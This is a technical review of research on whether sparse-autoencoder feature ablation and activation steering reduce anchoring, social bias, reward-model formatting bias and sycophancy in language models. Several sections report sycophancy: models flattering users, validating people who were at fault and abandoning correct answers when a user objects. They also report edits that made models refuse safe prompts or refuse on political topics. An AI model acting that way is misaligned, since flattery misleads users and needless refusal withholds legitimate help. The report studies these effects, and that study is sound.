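Owusu and colleagues have made the most detailed attempt so far to locate anchoring inside language models. They swapped the activations of ordinary model components between prompts, without using an SAE or editing any features, so any conclusion about feature edits is an inference from their results.

The researchers took 100 numerical questions from a psychology dataset and gave each one nine answer options, including the true value, a low anchor and a high anchor. For one question, the true value is 27 days and the anchors are 15 and 49. The anchored prompt begins by stating the anchor in an irrelevant sentence about a slot machine. The control prompt replaces the anchor with a string of Xs of the same token length. The researchers also varied the order of the options.

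The amount of anchoring measured depended heavily on the number of answer options. For the instruction-tuned Qwen model, the low anchor lowered the average estimate and the high anchor raised it on 66% of the questions with nine options, but on only 2% with two. A test with too few options could therefore show little anchoring for an edit to remove.

To find the parts of the model that carry the effect, Owusu and colleagues treated it as a network of attention heads and MLPs, joined by connections through which one component takes another's output as input. They scored every component and connection by multiplying the difference in its activation between the two prompts by the gradient of $m$, as the ablation formula above does for SAE features. The table uses NAP-IG for components and EAP-IG for connections. Both average the gradient over several points between the two prompts, so they depend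 less on a linear approximation at a single point.

A high score is only an estimate, so they checked the rankings with an intervention. They ran the control prompt, kept the top-ranked parts of the model as they were and replaced all other activations with those from the anchored prompt. They measured how much of the difference in $m$ between the two prompts the retained parts recovered, and combined the results for sets of different sizes into a summary score. A summary score near 1 means that even small sets recover most of the difference. Random sets of connections scored between 0.25 and 0.33.

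| Model | $B$, low / high anchor | Connections (EAP-IG), low / high | Components (NAP-IG), low / high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.28 / −2.29 | 0.97 / 0.97 | 0.71 / 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | −3.69 / −7.10 | 0.96 / 0.97 | 0.65 / 0.63 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.12 / −0.31 | 0.94 / 0.97 | 0.71 / 0.63 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −0.78 / −1.41 | 0.92 / 0.95 | 0.66 / 0.60 |

All four models show anchoring in both directions. Measured by $B$, it is much stronger in the instruction-tuned models, though that may partly reflect the choice of measure. In Llama, instruction tuning made $B$ for high anchors more than four times as large, while the shift in the model's average estimate fell by almost half. Questions with a larger change in $m$ tended to show a larger shift in the estimate, but the correlation ranged from 0.18 to 0.75.

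Connections recover the anchoring signal better than components in every case. Earlier work found the same advantage on other tasks, so this result doesn't distinguish biases from simple behaviours. Connections are also smaller units, so a set of them can include what one component sends to the answer without including what it sends elsewhere.

That difference could still matter for feature edits. An edit to the residual stream changes what every later component reads at that position, not just the components that carry the anchor. If anchoring depends on particular connections, ablating a feature could remove the anchor's influence but also remove information that other components should still use. The edit would then do damage even though the feature was correctly labelled and had a real effect on $B$.

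The comparison between low and high anchors is more encouraging. About two-thirds of the top 5% of connections were the same for both kinds of anchor, and connections ranked on one kind worked almost as well on the other, with scores of 0.93 to 0.98. A single edit might therefore reduce the effect of both. But the control version of the opening sentence has only Xs in place of the anchor, so the shared connections may simply be the ones that carry any number from that sentence to the answer. A control with a relevant number there would help test this.

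Instruction tuning had a larger effect. The base and instruction-tuned versions of a model shared about 65% of their top connections, but small sets did not always transfer. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the model's own top 5% of connections recovered 92% of the difference for low anchors, while the top 5% from the instruction-tuned version recovered only 29%. Small sets often transferred well for high anchors, and some overshot the full difference, so individual figures at this size are noisy. Larger sets transferred well. Since most open SAEs come from base models, a researcher who finds anchoring features in one should check them again before editing a chat model.

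The study uses one dataset, one answer format and a measure that compares only two of the nine options. Other pathways may be involved in open-ended estimates, where the model can write out its reasoning first.

### How early anchoring acts

Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, had already looked for anchoring inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of the model into another and, again, does not involve an SAE. They added noise to the tokens of interest, such as the anchor and the words "higher" and "lower". They then restored the original activations one token and one layer at a time, and measured how far the model's predictions returned to normal.

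Restoring the anchor-related tokens had a noticeable effect only before the middle layers, and Huang and colleagues conclude that anchoring is a shallow effect. The patching experiment covered only ten questions, all chosen from those where the model had already shown anchoring. It also measured how much the predictions depend on the anchor tokens rather than the bias shift against a matched control.

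Another possible explanation for the early effect is that attention copies information from the anchor's position to the end of the prompt. After that, restoring activations at the anchor's position would make little difference, even if the anchor still influenced the answer. An edit at a middle layer would then have to act on the final tokens. The results of Owusu and colleagues only partly agree with a shallow effect, because the important connections start in early layers in the Llama models but in middle to late layers in the Qwen models.

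Huang and colleagues also tried to reduce anchoring with prompts, fine-tuning and a changed decoding method. The table shows the share of their 100 questions on which the models were anchored. Sixty of the 100 questions first ask whether the answer is higher or lower than the anchor, and the other forty only mention an irrelevant number.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
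| None | 34.7% | 40.0% |
| Prompt to think carefully | 36.8% | 43.0% |
| Background knowledge in the prompt | 50.5% | 40.0% |
| Second attempt at the answer | 38.4% | 48.0% |
| Fine-tuning on unbiased conversations | 33.3% | 37.0% |
| Contrasting early and final layers when decoding | 37.5–38.5% | 38.0–40.0% |
| Prompt to set independent criteria first | 24.7% | 40.8% |

Most of the methods did little or made things worse. The only large improvement came from asking the model to set its own criteria before answering, and only in Llama. This prompt helped both models on questions that ask for a comparison with the anchor. On questions that only mention a number, the share of anchored questions rose in both models, although the average size of the effect fell slightly in Llama. Part of the rise may not be anchoring, because the measure for these questions counts a change in either direction,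 not just towards the anchor.

These results suggest that anchoring is not easy to remove by general means, such as asking the model to take more care. Fine-tuning hardly helped either, although it can change far more of the model than a single feature edit does. None of these methods changes an identified feature, so the results don't test the argument about feature edits.

### Could one feature be enough?

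The argument is much weaker if a single early feature marks the biasing cue. Suppose this feature is active only on the anchored prompt, and the three later features in the example, along with whatever carries the remaining −0.6, all depend on it. Ablating it would then bring $m$ on the anchored prompt back to 1.0 and $B$ to zero. The same bias can therefore look spread across many features at a late layer but concentrated in one at an early layer. The patching results for Llama are compatible with this, although they don't identify a feature.

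Hoang and colleagues provide some evidence that a small set of features can be enough for a task that depends on the prompt. In one of their tasks, the prompt assigns a label to each set of trigger words, and the model has to find the trigger words in a new list and give the matching label. When they ablated nine features of a TopK SAE together and added the reconstruction error back, accuracy fell from 100% to 18%. When they instead ablated nine random features with similar activity, accuracy averaged 94%. Ablating the targeted features reduced accuracy more than ablating random ones in all twelve combinations of task and SAE, but the effect varied widely, and in one case accuracy fell by only 4 percentage points.

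But disabling a task is easier than removing a bias. Hoang and colleagues selected features that were active on at least 90% of a task's examples, and several of these features recurred across tasks. Such features may well carry anchors, but presumably they also carry numbers that the model needs. Ablating them could reduce anchoring by making the model ignore the prompt, which would do more harm than good when the model has to read a price or a date.

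A feature for the topic of the cue would have the opposite problem. Ablating a slot-machine feature might reduce anchoring when the number comes from a slot machine, but there is no reason to expect it to help when the number is a count of socks in a drawer, another cue that Huang and colleagues use. The ideal feature would mark a number as irrelevant to the question. Such a feature probably does not exist in a form that ablation could use, because a model that clearly represented the number as irrelevant might not be anchored by it.

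*Anchors in the Machine* gives a further reason for doubt, though it measured the influence of parts of the prompt and not the model's internals. It split each prompt into four parts, including the anchor, and calculated how much each part contributed to the probability of an answer, averaged over all combinations of the other parts. Models whose estimates moved towards the higher anchor did not always show a larger contribution from the anchor part. This may be because the number affects the estimate mainly in combination with the question that follows it. If so, ablating a feature for the number alone would be an imprecise way to remove the effect.

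To test this directly with an SAE, a researcher would rank features by the product in the ablation formula, ablate the top one at each of several layers, and measure $B$ again. If one feature is enough, $B$ should move close to zero for both low and high anchors and for several kinds of cue, while the control answers stay the same and the model still uses relevant numbers.

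## Do feature edits reduce social bias?

Feature edits can reduce social bias, but the effect depends heavily on the task and on how researchers choose the features. Ablation works best when particular words or symbols mark the cue, such as "she" in a biography. On stereotypes about professions, edits to features chosen by the same method reduced racial bias but made a bias about education much worse.

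Social bias should be easier to target than anchoring, because names, pronouns and group words in the text identify the social group involved. But the model also needs to recognise gender for tasks such as working out whom a pronoun refers to. A good edit would preserve that ability while stopping gender from affecting answers where it is irrelevant.

### Gender in a classifier of biographies

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) introduced SHIFT, a method for removing an unwanted cue from a classifier, in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They trained a simple classifier to tell professors from nurses using a language model's activations on short professional biographies. Every professor in the training set was male and every nurse was female, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender alone. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

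The researchers first estimated which SAE features contributed most to the classifier's decisions. They then read the passages that activate each feature and judged whether it was relevant to the person's profession. They judged 55 of 67 features irrelevant in Pythia-70M, a very small model, and 43 of 46 in Gemma 2 2B, and set these features to zero. In a second version, they also retrained the classifier on the same one-sided biographies afterwards.

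The table shows the results on the balanced test set. "Gender" is how often the classifier's output matches the person's gender, so 50% means gender no longer predicts the output. "Worst group" is the classifier's lowest accuracy among the four groups.

| Measure | No edit | Ablating random features | SHIFT | SHIFT with retraining | Training on balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia: profession | 61.9% | 61.8% | 88.5% | 93.1% | 93.0% |
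| Pythia: gender | 87.4% | 87.5% | 54.0% | 52.0% | 49.4% |
| Pythia: worst group | 24.4% | 24.4% | 76.0% | 89.0% | 91.9% |
| Gemma: profession | 67.7% | 67.3% | 76.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Gemma: gender | 81.9% | 82.3% | 51.5% | 52.4% | 50.6% |
| Gemma: worst group | 18.2% | 18.0% | 50.0% | 92.9% | 93.1% |

SHIFT removed nearly all of the classifier's dependence on gender, and with retraining it did about as well as training on balanced data. Ablating the same number of random features had no effect, so the result depends on which features are ablated. In Gemma, the ablation also removed information about professions, which retraining restored. A method without an SAE, which classifies each biography by its similarity to a list of concepts, reached 90.2% on Gemma, between SHIFT's results without and with retraining.

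However, the task is too easy to show that SHIFT can remove a bias that depends on more than individual words. Critics repeated the Pythia experiment but ablated only the ten rejected features directly after the embedding layer, where the model has only looked up each token. This gave a profession accuracy of 85.6% and a worst-group accuracy of 72.3%. Ablating only the other 45 gave 84% and 58.5%. The critics also deleted pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies and trained a classifier on layer 1, which reached 93.7% accuracy without any feature edit.

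The critics object to the dataset, not to SHIFT itself. They accept that similar methods have since given promising results on more complex datasets, but they consider those settings fairly artificial too. They knew of no study that had separated concepts such as sycophancy and correctness in this way. The test biographies also had the same form as the training ones, and the bias was in a classifier that the researchers had deliberately trained on one-sided data. A chat model's own stereotypes may be harder to remove.

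### Anthropic's case study

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (Durmus and colleagues, 2024) tested whether feature steering, the kind of edit behind the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration, could reduce social bias in Claude 3 Sonnet. Its appendix lists the 29 features tested, with labels including "gender bias awareness", "racism, discrimination, offense", "neutrality, impartiality, objectivity" and "political neutrality".

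The researchers found that edits with strengths from −5 to 5 did not significantly reduce accuracy on MMLU or on PubMedQA, a test of medical questions. This range was similar for most features. Stronger edits damaged the output. For example, when the researchers set the gender bias awareness feature to 12 and asked the model to complete a sentence about a nurse, it instead discussed the number of women in elementary teaching.

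Social bias was measured with BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about short scenes involving people from different groups. Turning up the neutrality feature lowered the overall bias score. Turning up the gender bias awareness feature raised it, although the label might suggest the opposite. This may be because texts about gender bias are full of stereotypes, so the feature's direction promotes stereotypes as well as awareness of bias. A feature's label does not reliably predict whether turning up the feature will reduce bias.

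The edits also affected biases they were not meant to change. The effects were varied and sometimes unexpected across BBQ's nine categories, which include age, religion and disability. The same was true for separate questions about immigration.

Editing the neutrality feature lowered both bias and accuracy on BBQ. Some BBQ questions can be answered from the text, while for others the right answer is "unknown". A model that chose "unknown" more often would look less biased on the second type and less accurate on the first, so part of the reduction in bias may be greater reluctance to answer. O'Brien and colleagues summarise the study as finding fewer biases but worse performance, and they compare this with their own results on refusal. That summary fits the neutrality feature but is too negative about the other edits within the moderate range, most of which left BBQ accuracy largely unchanged.

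Durmus and colleagues compared feature steering with prompting on political questions. They wrote five prompts on abortion and five on immigration, each telling the model to hold a particular view. The share of anti-abortion answers ranged from 13% to 83% across the abortion prompts, and the share of anti-immigration answers ranged from 4% to 55% across the immigration prompts. Prompts had side effects too, as the share of anti-abortion answers varied from 30% to 52% depending on the immigration prompt. The researchers concluded that neither method was clearly better. But they were comparing ways to change the model's opinions, so their results don't show whether a prompt asking for unbiased answers would have matched the neutrality feature on BBQ.

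The feature labels are based on ordinary text, but the tests used multiple-choice questions. This difference makes the effects more convincing than those of SHIFT, even though they were less consistent.

### Stereotypes about professions

In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) tested whether ablation can remove stereotypes and leave the recognition of demographic groups intact. They gave the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B lists of eight names or professions and asked it to label each one. It labelled names by race or gender, and the researchers counted the correct labels. It labelled professions by race, gender or level of education. They used 400 names and 41 professions.

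A profession has no correct race or gender, so they compared the model's answers with a reference distribution:

$$KL(P\,\|\,R) = \sum_c P(c)\,\log\frac{P(c)}{R(c)}$$

Here $P(c)$ is the share of answers that give label $c$ for a profession, and $R(c)$ is the share in the reference. The reference gives every label an equal share for race and gender, and comes from US labour statistics for education. The divergence is zero when the two distributions match. With base-2 logarithms, a model that calls a nurse female in all eight answers has a gender divergence of 1, and one that does so in seven of eight has a divergence of 0.46.

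Shan and Mueller used the Gemma Scope SAEs and set 100 features per layer to zero at the last token before the model writes its label. They chose the features mainly by attribution, which estimates how much each feature contributes to the probability of the label the model gives, or by correlation, which measures how closely a feature's activation tracks a demographic category. They found features on one task and tested them on the others, so the "race, names" rows below show what happens to stereotypes about professions when the features come from names.

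| Features found on | Selected by | Names labelled correctly | Divergence for professions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race, no edit | | 94.9% | 0.910 |
| Race, names | Attribution | 92.9% | 0.599 |
| Race, names | Correlation | 95.2% | 1.125 |
| Race, professions | Attribution | 94.3% | 0.700 |
| Race, professions | Correlation | 81.1% | 1.011 |
| Gender, no edit | | 87.3% | 0.686 |
| Gender, names | Attribution | 88.0% | 0.644 |
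| Gender, names | Correlation | 87.5% | 0.656 |
| Gender, professions | Attribution | 87.3% | 0.662 |
| Gender, professions | Correlation | 87.6% | 0.690 |
| Education, no edit | | | 1.692 |
| Education, professions | Attribution | | 2.969 |
| Education, professions | Correlation | | 1.172 |

For race, ablating the features selected by attribution reduced the divergence by up to 34% and lowered recognition by at most 2 percentage points. Ablating those selected by correlation increased the bias, and in one case it also made the model much worse at recognising names. Ablating the features that both methods selected on race and names nearly doubled the divergence, to 1.784. A feature that tracks race therefore does not necessarily produce the stereotype, and ablating it can increase the bias.

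The gender result is weaker than a 6% reduction sounds. The average divergence fell from 0.686 to 0.644, and nearly all of that reduction came from drops of 0.59 for cooks and 0.54 each for CEOs and supervisors. Each profession appears only eight times in the test, and changing one of eight identical answers lowers a profession's divergence by 0.54. The whole effect may therefore amount to about three different answers out of 328. Equal outcomes may be a difficult target for internal edits in general. *DSO*, an Apple paper on activation steering, notes that current methods struggle when the goal is equal probabilities across demographic groups.

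The changes in the race result were larger but uneven. The divergence fell by about 1 to 1.5 for developers, cashiers, engineers and sheriffs, and rose by 0.16 to 0.36 for counsellors, carpenters, sewers and janitors. The model's output also became less reliable, with only 73.6% of labels in the race and profession category valid on average across the ablations, compared with at least 93% in the other categories. Shan and Mueller drop invalid answers before calculating the divergence, so the reduction may partly reflect which answers remained.

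For education, the two selection methods had opposite effects. After the attribution ablation, the model answered "Bachelor" far too often. Its answers for teachers, for instance, went from 75% bachelor's and 25% master's degrees to 100% bachelor's. The correlation ablation brought the answers closer to the labour statistics on average, but some of the changes weren't sensible. For lawyers, doctoral degrees fell from 100% of answers to 43%, with the rest split between bachelor's and master's, although American lawyers normally need a professional degree.

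It is also unclear what the attribution features represent. The most important ones responded to numbers, dates, technical terms and code, and hardly any responded to demographic groups. Shan and Mueller suggest that the model associates formal language with competence, and competence with particular groups. A simpler possibility is that some of these features help the model produce a list in the requested format, and that ablating them disturbs its answers more generally. Two results support this. Ablating attribution features raised perplexity, here a measure of irregular formatting, by 30% on average, compared with 4% for correlation features. Ablating the education attribution features also lowered the gender divergence to 0.619, further than either method did with features found on gender tasks.

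The order of the output mattered too. When Shan and Mueller asked for the label before the word instead of after it, every ablation of race features increased racial bias and reduced the recognition of names. For gender, the ablations still tended to reduce bias, but they also reduced recognition.

The most encouraging evidence comes from Winogender, in which the model reads a sentence that mentions a person by occupation and decides whom a pronoun refers to. In 240 of the 720 sentences, the correct answer conflicts with the occupation's more common gender. Shan and Mueller ablated the features they had found on gender and professions, at every other layer. With attribution features, accuracy on the conflicting sentences rose from 70% to 80%. The published accuracies imply that it fell only from 87% to 85% on the sentences with "he" or "she" that fit the stereotype. The gap between the two,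 which is close to a bias shift, therefore shrank from about 17 percentage points to 5.

One reason for caution is that all four feature sets reduced the gap to between 5 and 7 points, including the correlation set, which had not reduced gender bias at all on the original task. The sets may share the features that matter for pronouns, or many other ablations of this size might have had the same effect. Ablating random features, as Marks and colleagues did, would help distinguish these explanations.

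The findings may also be specific to one model. In Gemma 2 2B, attribution reduced gender bias by about 24% and racial bias by only 2.5–3.9%, the reverse of the pattern in the larger model. But Gemma 2 2B recognised race from names only 62% of the time, which makes its results harder to interpret. Shan and Mueller could not run the ablations on Llama models because the attribution scores from the available SAEs were zero or too low to be useful.

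The measured effect of dense steering can depend on the form of the test. In *Shifting Perspectives*, Siddique, Khalid and colleagues computed steering vectors for eight kinds of social bias from BBQ questions and tuned them on BBQ. The vectors improved results by 12.8% on BBQ, 8.3% on CLEAR-Bias and only 1% on StereoSet. A researcher who had tested only on BBQ would have greatly overestimated how well the method generalises, and the same could easily happen with feature edits.

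### Formatting bias in reward models

A reward model scores a chat model's answers, and developers use the scores to train the chat model. Reward models often prefer an answer with headings and bold text to the same answer in plain text. This preference for formatting isn't a social bias, but it also has a visible cue, and researchers can easily make pairs of answers that differ only in that cue.

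In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) had another language model write 500 answers with Markdown formatting and strip the formatting from a copy of each. They looked for SAE features that were consistently more active on the formatted version and kept the top ten across layers 0 to 9. They then set these features to zero in six reward models based on Llama 3.1 8B.

They tested the edit on RM-Bench, where a reward model has to prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one. The correct answer has the better formatting in the Easy comparisons, both answers have the same formatting in the Normal ones, and the incorrect answer has the better formatting in the Hard ones. A model that ignored formatting would do about equally well on all three. The table gives the average accuracy of the six models, calculated from their individual results. For the last row, Sun and colleagues used dense steering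 to subtract the average difference between formatted and plain answers.

| Method | Easy | Normal | Hard | Gap between Easy and Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 88.1% | 74.2% | 46.2% | 41.9 points |
| Feature ablation | 83.0% | 73.1% | 53.5% | 29.5 points |
| Dense steering | 41.7% | 52.1% | 60.8% | −19.1 points |

The ablation removed almost a third of the gap and lowered accuracy on the Normal comparisons by only 1 point. The fall in Easy accuracy is part of the intended effect, because formatting no longer helps the model as much when it favours the correct answer. The ablation formula predicts this for a feature that is active on the formatted answer and mostly inactive on the plain one.

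Sun and colleagues overstate their case when they conclude from the damage done by dense steering that sparse features are a prerequisite for effective debiasing. In two of the six models, dense steering reversed the preference, with Easy accuracy near 20% and Hard accuracy above 80%, which suggests that the edit was far too strong. A weaker edit might have worked better. The reversal also shows that the linear approximation, under which dense steering leaves a bias unchanged, fails for large edits.

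SteerRM replaces the residual stream with the SAE's edited reconstruction, which drops the reconstruction error. Using the reconstruction without ablating any feature changed the reward by 0.65 to 1.14 on average at these layers. Dropping the error may explain some of the change in accuracy, but probably not most of it, since Easy accuracy fell and Hard accuracy rose in all six models while Normal accuracy hardly changed. The edit had a similar effect on a reward model based on Gemma 2 2B, where Hard accuracy rose from 39.1% to 44.8%.

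The features did not always transfer well between models. Sun and colleagues found ten features in one reward model, Skywork, and ablated them in another, Tulu. Hard accuracy rose from 34% to 62%, but Easy accuracy fell from 92% to 54% and Normal accuracy fell by 10 points. Both models have the same base, so they may share the features but use them differently.

Most of the formatting features were in layers 1 to 3, and the text that activated them most strongly contained symbols such as the double asterisks that mark bold text. The search covered only the first ten layers because the SAEs reconstructed later layers poorly. The test questions were new, but they contained the same kind of formatting as the pairs used to find the features. As with the biographies, the edit mainly had to detect particular tokens.

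Sun and colleagues also tried a cue less tied to specific tokens. They added polite phrases such as "glad to help" to the incorrect answers in 200 comparisons, which lowered Skywork's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%. After they ablated features for politeness, accuracy rose to 66.0%. This is promising, but the recovery amounts to only ten comparisons, and the phrases are still easy to spot in the text.

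### Political answers

Ablating features for a topic can also stop a model from answering questions about it. In *Beyond the Surface*, Kabir, Esterling and Dong (2025) used 1,000 questions with two possible answers, one of them politically liberal. They first steered the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B towards conservative answers, using either a dense direction or one built from selected SAE features. Both methods worked on Gemma with almost no refusals, whereas Llama mostly refused more often.

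Kabir and colleagues then set 71 political features in Gemma to zero. The model had rarely refused before, but after the edit it refused more often on most topics, up to about 17% of the time. They conclude that it had lost some of the concepts it needed to answer, so it refused instead. They also note that a few answers were missing because the model failed to follow the instructions.

The reported result is about refusals, not about whether the remaining answers became less liberal, so it is not evidence of reduced bias. It does show a risk of choosing features by topic, because the model may need those features to discuss the topic at all. The researchers chose the features using 874 of the questions and tested the ablation on the other 126. Because the test questions had the same form, the effect could differ in longer political discussions.

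## Do feature edits reduce sycophancy?

Feature steering can make a chat model flatter people less, but it has little effect on how often the model gives up a correct answer when a user objects. In a medical model, ablating the features that responded most strongly to a wrong opinion corrected none of the answers. Most of these experiments include only cases where the person is wrong or at fault, so they can't show whether the model judges better or just disagrees more.

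Sycophancy is also harder to search for than gender or formatting because no particular words mark it. For example, "you're right" is sycophantic only if the user is wrong.

### Measuring sycophancy

The most direct test is to ask the model the same question with and without the user's opinion. The control prompt contains only a multiple-choice question, and the other prompt adds "I think the answer is B", where B is wrong. The bias shift is the increase in how often the model chooses B. A plain statement of opinion produces this shift in several model families, and presenting the user as an expert barely increases it.

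Other tests leave the opinion out of the first prompt. The model answers, the user objects without giving a reason, and the score is the share of correct answers that the model changes to wrong ones. Using the first answer as the control slightly overstates the objection's effect, because a model may also change some answers when someone simply asks again.

Neither score is enough to judge an edit if the user is always wrong. The invented numbers below show why.

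| | Agrees when the user is wrong | Agrees when the user is right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 60% | 95% | 35 points |
| Edit A | 30% | 93% | 63 points |
| Edit B | 30% | 65% | 35 points |

Both edits halve how often the model agrees with users who are wrong, but edit B just makes the model disagree more often, whether or not the user is right. Similarly, clamping a refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini made the model refuse both safe and unsafe prompts more often.

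An edit that removes all influence of users' opinions will make the model less accurate on questions it can't answer correctly by itself, because those opinions are useful evidence. On questions it can answer, the model will still agree with users who are right.

### Steering with features for being addressed

*No Matter Who You Are* (Sun, Jun and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the one behind *SteerRM*) reports the broadest test of feature steering on sycophancy. A base model continues a text, whereas a chat model replies to someone. Sun, Jun and colleagues call this quality of being directed at someone "addressivity", and they suspect that chat models are sycophantic because their training rewards them for satisfying whoever they address.

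To find the relevant features, they compared pairs of inputs that had the same content but differed in one cue. For the template cue, the text appeared either in the model's own chat format or in a different one. For the context cue, they instructed the model either to respond to the user or to continue the text. For the pronoun cue, an opinion belonged either to the user or to someone else, such as a friend. For each cue, they chose the feature whose average activation during the reply rose most when the cue was present and the one whose average activation fell most.

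To reduce sycophancy, they steered with the feature that had fallen most, which is a feature for text with a weaker sense of an addressee. They added its direction rather than subtracting the other feature's. They chose the steering strength that had the largest effect on 100 of the test examples while keeping MMLU accuracy within 5% of the unedited model's.

The table shows the main results for two instruction-tuned models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. "Gives up correct answer" is the share of correct MMLU answers that became wrong after an objection. The other rows use forum posts in which people ask whether they behaved badly. Human readers had judged every poster to be at fault. "Validation" means affirming the poster's feelings and perspective, and "framing" means accepting the poster's assumptions uncritically. Both are in percentage points above the rate in human replies. The last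 column gives the range of averages for random features edited at the same layers and strengths.

| Measure | No edit | Template | Context | Pronoun | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma: gives up correct answer | 75.5% | 73.2% | 73.5% | 73.3% | 72–77% |
| Gemma: validation | 50.2 | 39.8 | 41.2 | 38.6 | 48–50 |
| Gemma: framing | 24.3 | 14.1 | 14.4 | 15.9 | 17–20 |
| Llama: gives up correct answer | 72.1% | 71.1% | 67.0% | 68.7% | 70–74% |
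| Llama: validation | 50.0 | 34.1 | 25.4 | 35.3 | 43–46 |
| Llama: framing | 35.8 | 29.8 | 21.6 | 28.1 | 27–28 |

The clearest effect is on validation, where all three edits did better than random features in both models. On the factual test, the edits made Gemma give up a correct answer about 2 percentage points less often, no more than random features did. In Llama, two of the three edits also did no better than random features on framing. Sun and colleagues conclude that random features produced no such effect, but that claim is too strong for the factual and framing tests. The comparison is imprecise, though, because the random features were tested on only 100 examples per benchmark.

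The reduction in validation doesn't seem to come from general damage to the model, because scores for instruction following and conversation quality hardly changed. But we can't tell whether the model got better at recognising bad behaviour or just became less warm to everyone. Testing this would require posts whose authors had behaved well. The score for giving up correct answers has the same limitation, because it leaves out users who object to a wrong answer. A general change in attitude is the more likely explanation, because steering adds the same vector to every prompt, which to a first approximation leaves a bias shift unchanged.

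The researchers also had the models debate a user who kept disagreeing without offering arguments. Edits reduced the average number of times Gemma reversed its position from 1.00 to between 0.58 and 0.71. In Llama, the average fell from 1.44 to between 0.62 and 1.14. Holding a position is reasonable when the user gives no arguments, but the same edit might make a model ignore a good argument.

Increasing sycophancy was easier than reducing it. When Gemma was steered with the feature for being in a conversation, the rate at which it abandoned correct answers rose to 85.1%, and its validation rate rose to 81 points above the human rate. The accuracy of its first answers on MMLU also fell from 71.5% to 66.6%. In a separate test, users proposed a wrong answer and asked for a yes or no. A similar feature from the base model raised the share of "yes" replies by 36 percentage points in the instruction-tuned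 Gemma, but by only 0.4 points in the instruction-tuned Llama. Since every proposed answer was wrong, the effect on Gemma could be a general preference for saying yes.

Most of the effects appeared only after instruction tuning. Across all measures and both directions of steering, 58 of 60 comparisons in the instruction-tuned Gemma were statistically significant in the intended direction, compared with none of 32 in the base model. For Llama, the figures were 54 of 60 in the instruction-tuned model and 4 of 32 in the base model. The base models could still work out who was being spoken to in a conversation, but they connected this ability to sycophancy less strongly than the instruction-tuned models did.

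Sun and colleagues then trained two base Gemma models on conversations in which the user's role was always labelled "John". The models were about as sycophantic towards people with other names as towards John. This suggests that one edit might work for all users, but it may also affect how the model treats users who are right.

### Projecting out encoder directions

*Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders* (Bărbălau, Păduraru et al., 2025) proposes an edit called Select-and-Project. Unlike ablation, the usual SAE edit, which uses a feature's decoder direction, it uses the encoder, because the encoder's weights determine which inputs activate the feature.

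The method starts with a reference set whose examples belong to two labelled groups. It selects the $k$ features that best separate the groups and trains a linear classifier on their values before the activation function. Write $r_i$ for the row of $W_{enc}$ that belongs to feature $i$, and $a_i$ for the weight that the classifier gives this feature. The edit combines the rows into one direction and removes everything in $x$ that lies along it:

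$$v = \sum_{i=1}^{k} a_i r_i, \qquad x' = x - \frac{v \cdot x}{v \cdot v}\,v$$

Afterwards $v \cdot x' = 0$ for every input, so the classifier gives every input the same score and can no longer separate the groups. The weights matter because features often mix the target with something useful. In images, for example, the features for men and women also carry information about people in general, such as their hair. If one feature gets a positive weight and the other a negative one, much of the shared part cancels and $v$ mostly describes the difference.

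This edit is directional ablation with a combined encoder direction, so it can change $x$ even where the selected features are inactive. In the example at the start of the report, the first feature is inactive on (1, 4, 1), so ablating it changes nothing. Projecting out its encoder row instead changes the vector to (2.28, 3.04, 1).

Bărbălau and colleagues tested the method by removing gender from a model's representations of images, and say it could also be applied to generative models. They report a gain of up to 3.2 times over the usual SAE edit, but this ratio can be misleading if the usual edit does badly. The table shows results for CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. Divergence measures how much the proportions of men and women in the retrieved images differ from those in the whole dataset. The hair-colour score is for the group on which the model does worst, and a score of 0.5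 is chance.

| Edit | How features were selected | Divergence | Hair-colour score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.114 | 0.755 |
| Usual SAE edit | Weights of a linear classifier | 0.260 | 0.521 |
| Usual SAE edit | Difference between the groups' distributions | 0.061 | 0.528 |
| Select-and-Project | Difference between the groups' distributions | 0.079 | 0.752 |

The published gain of 3.2 times comes from comparing Select-and-Project with the usual edit in the second row, which more than doubled the bias. With better-chosen features, the usual edit reduced the bias slightly more than Select-and-Project did. Select-and-Project's actual advantage in this experiment was that it preserved the hair-colour information, which the usual edit almost destroyed.

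If researchers applied the method to sycophancy, the result would depend a lot on the reference set. If the users in it are always wrong, agreeing with them is always an error, so the classifier cannot learn to separate agreement from error. The projection might then remove the model's tendency to agree with anyone. Including users who are right would give the classifier a chance to learn the difference.

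### Colleagues' opinions in a medical model

The clearest negative result for feature ablation comes from *Probing Bias Formation in Medical LLMs through Activation Steering* (Ayadi and Hautli-Janisz, 2026). They gave MedGemma-27B, a medical version of Google's Gemma 3, 1,273 questions based on the US medical licensing exam. Each question appeared once on its own and once with a sentence claiming that most of the model's colleagues believed a particular wrong answer. This tests conformity to colleagues more than deference to the user, but the prompts are well matched. On 135 questions (10.6%), the model answered correctly without the sentence and switched to the suggested answer with it.

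Ayadi and Hautli-Janisz used these 135 cases to find the SAE features at layers 27 and 28 whose activations differed most between the two prompts. Ablating these features corrected none of the answers. Subtracting them with extra strength didn't help either.

The paper concludes that the bias is highly distributed and that the model bypasses the suppressed features. A highly distributed bias is plausible, because the differences in activation declined slowly over the 500 top-ranked features. But the evidence doesn't show that the model bypasses the suppressed features. An edit counted as a success only if the final answer became correct, and ablation can remove part of a bias without changing the answer, as the anchoring example showed. The ablated features may have carried too little of the bias. The SAEs may also have missed much of it, since they came from Gemma Scope 2 and allowed only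 about 10 to 20 active features per token.

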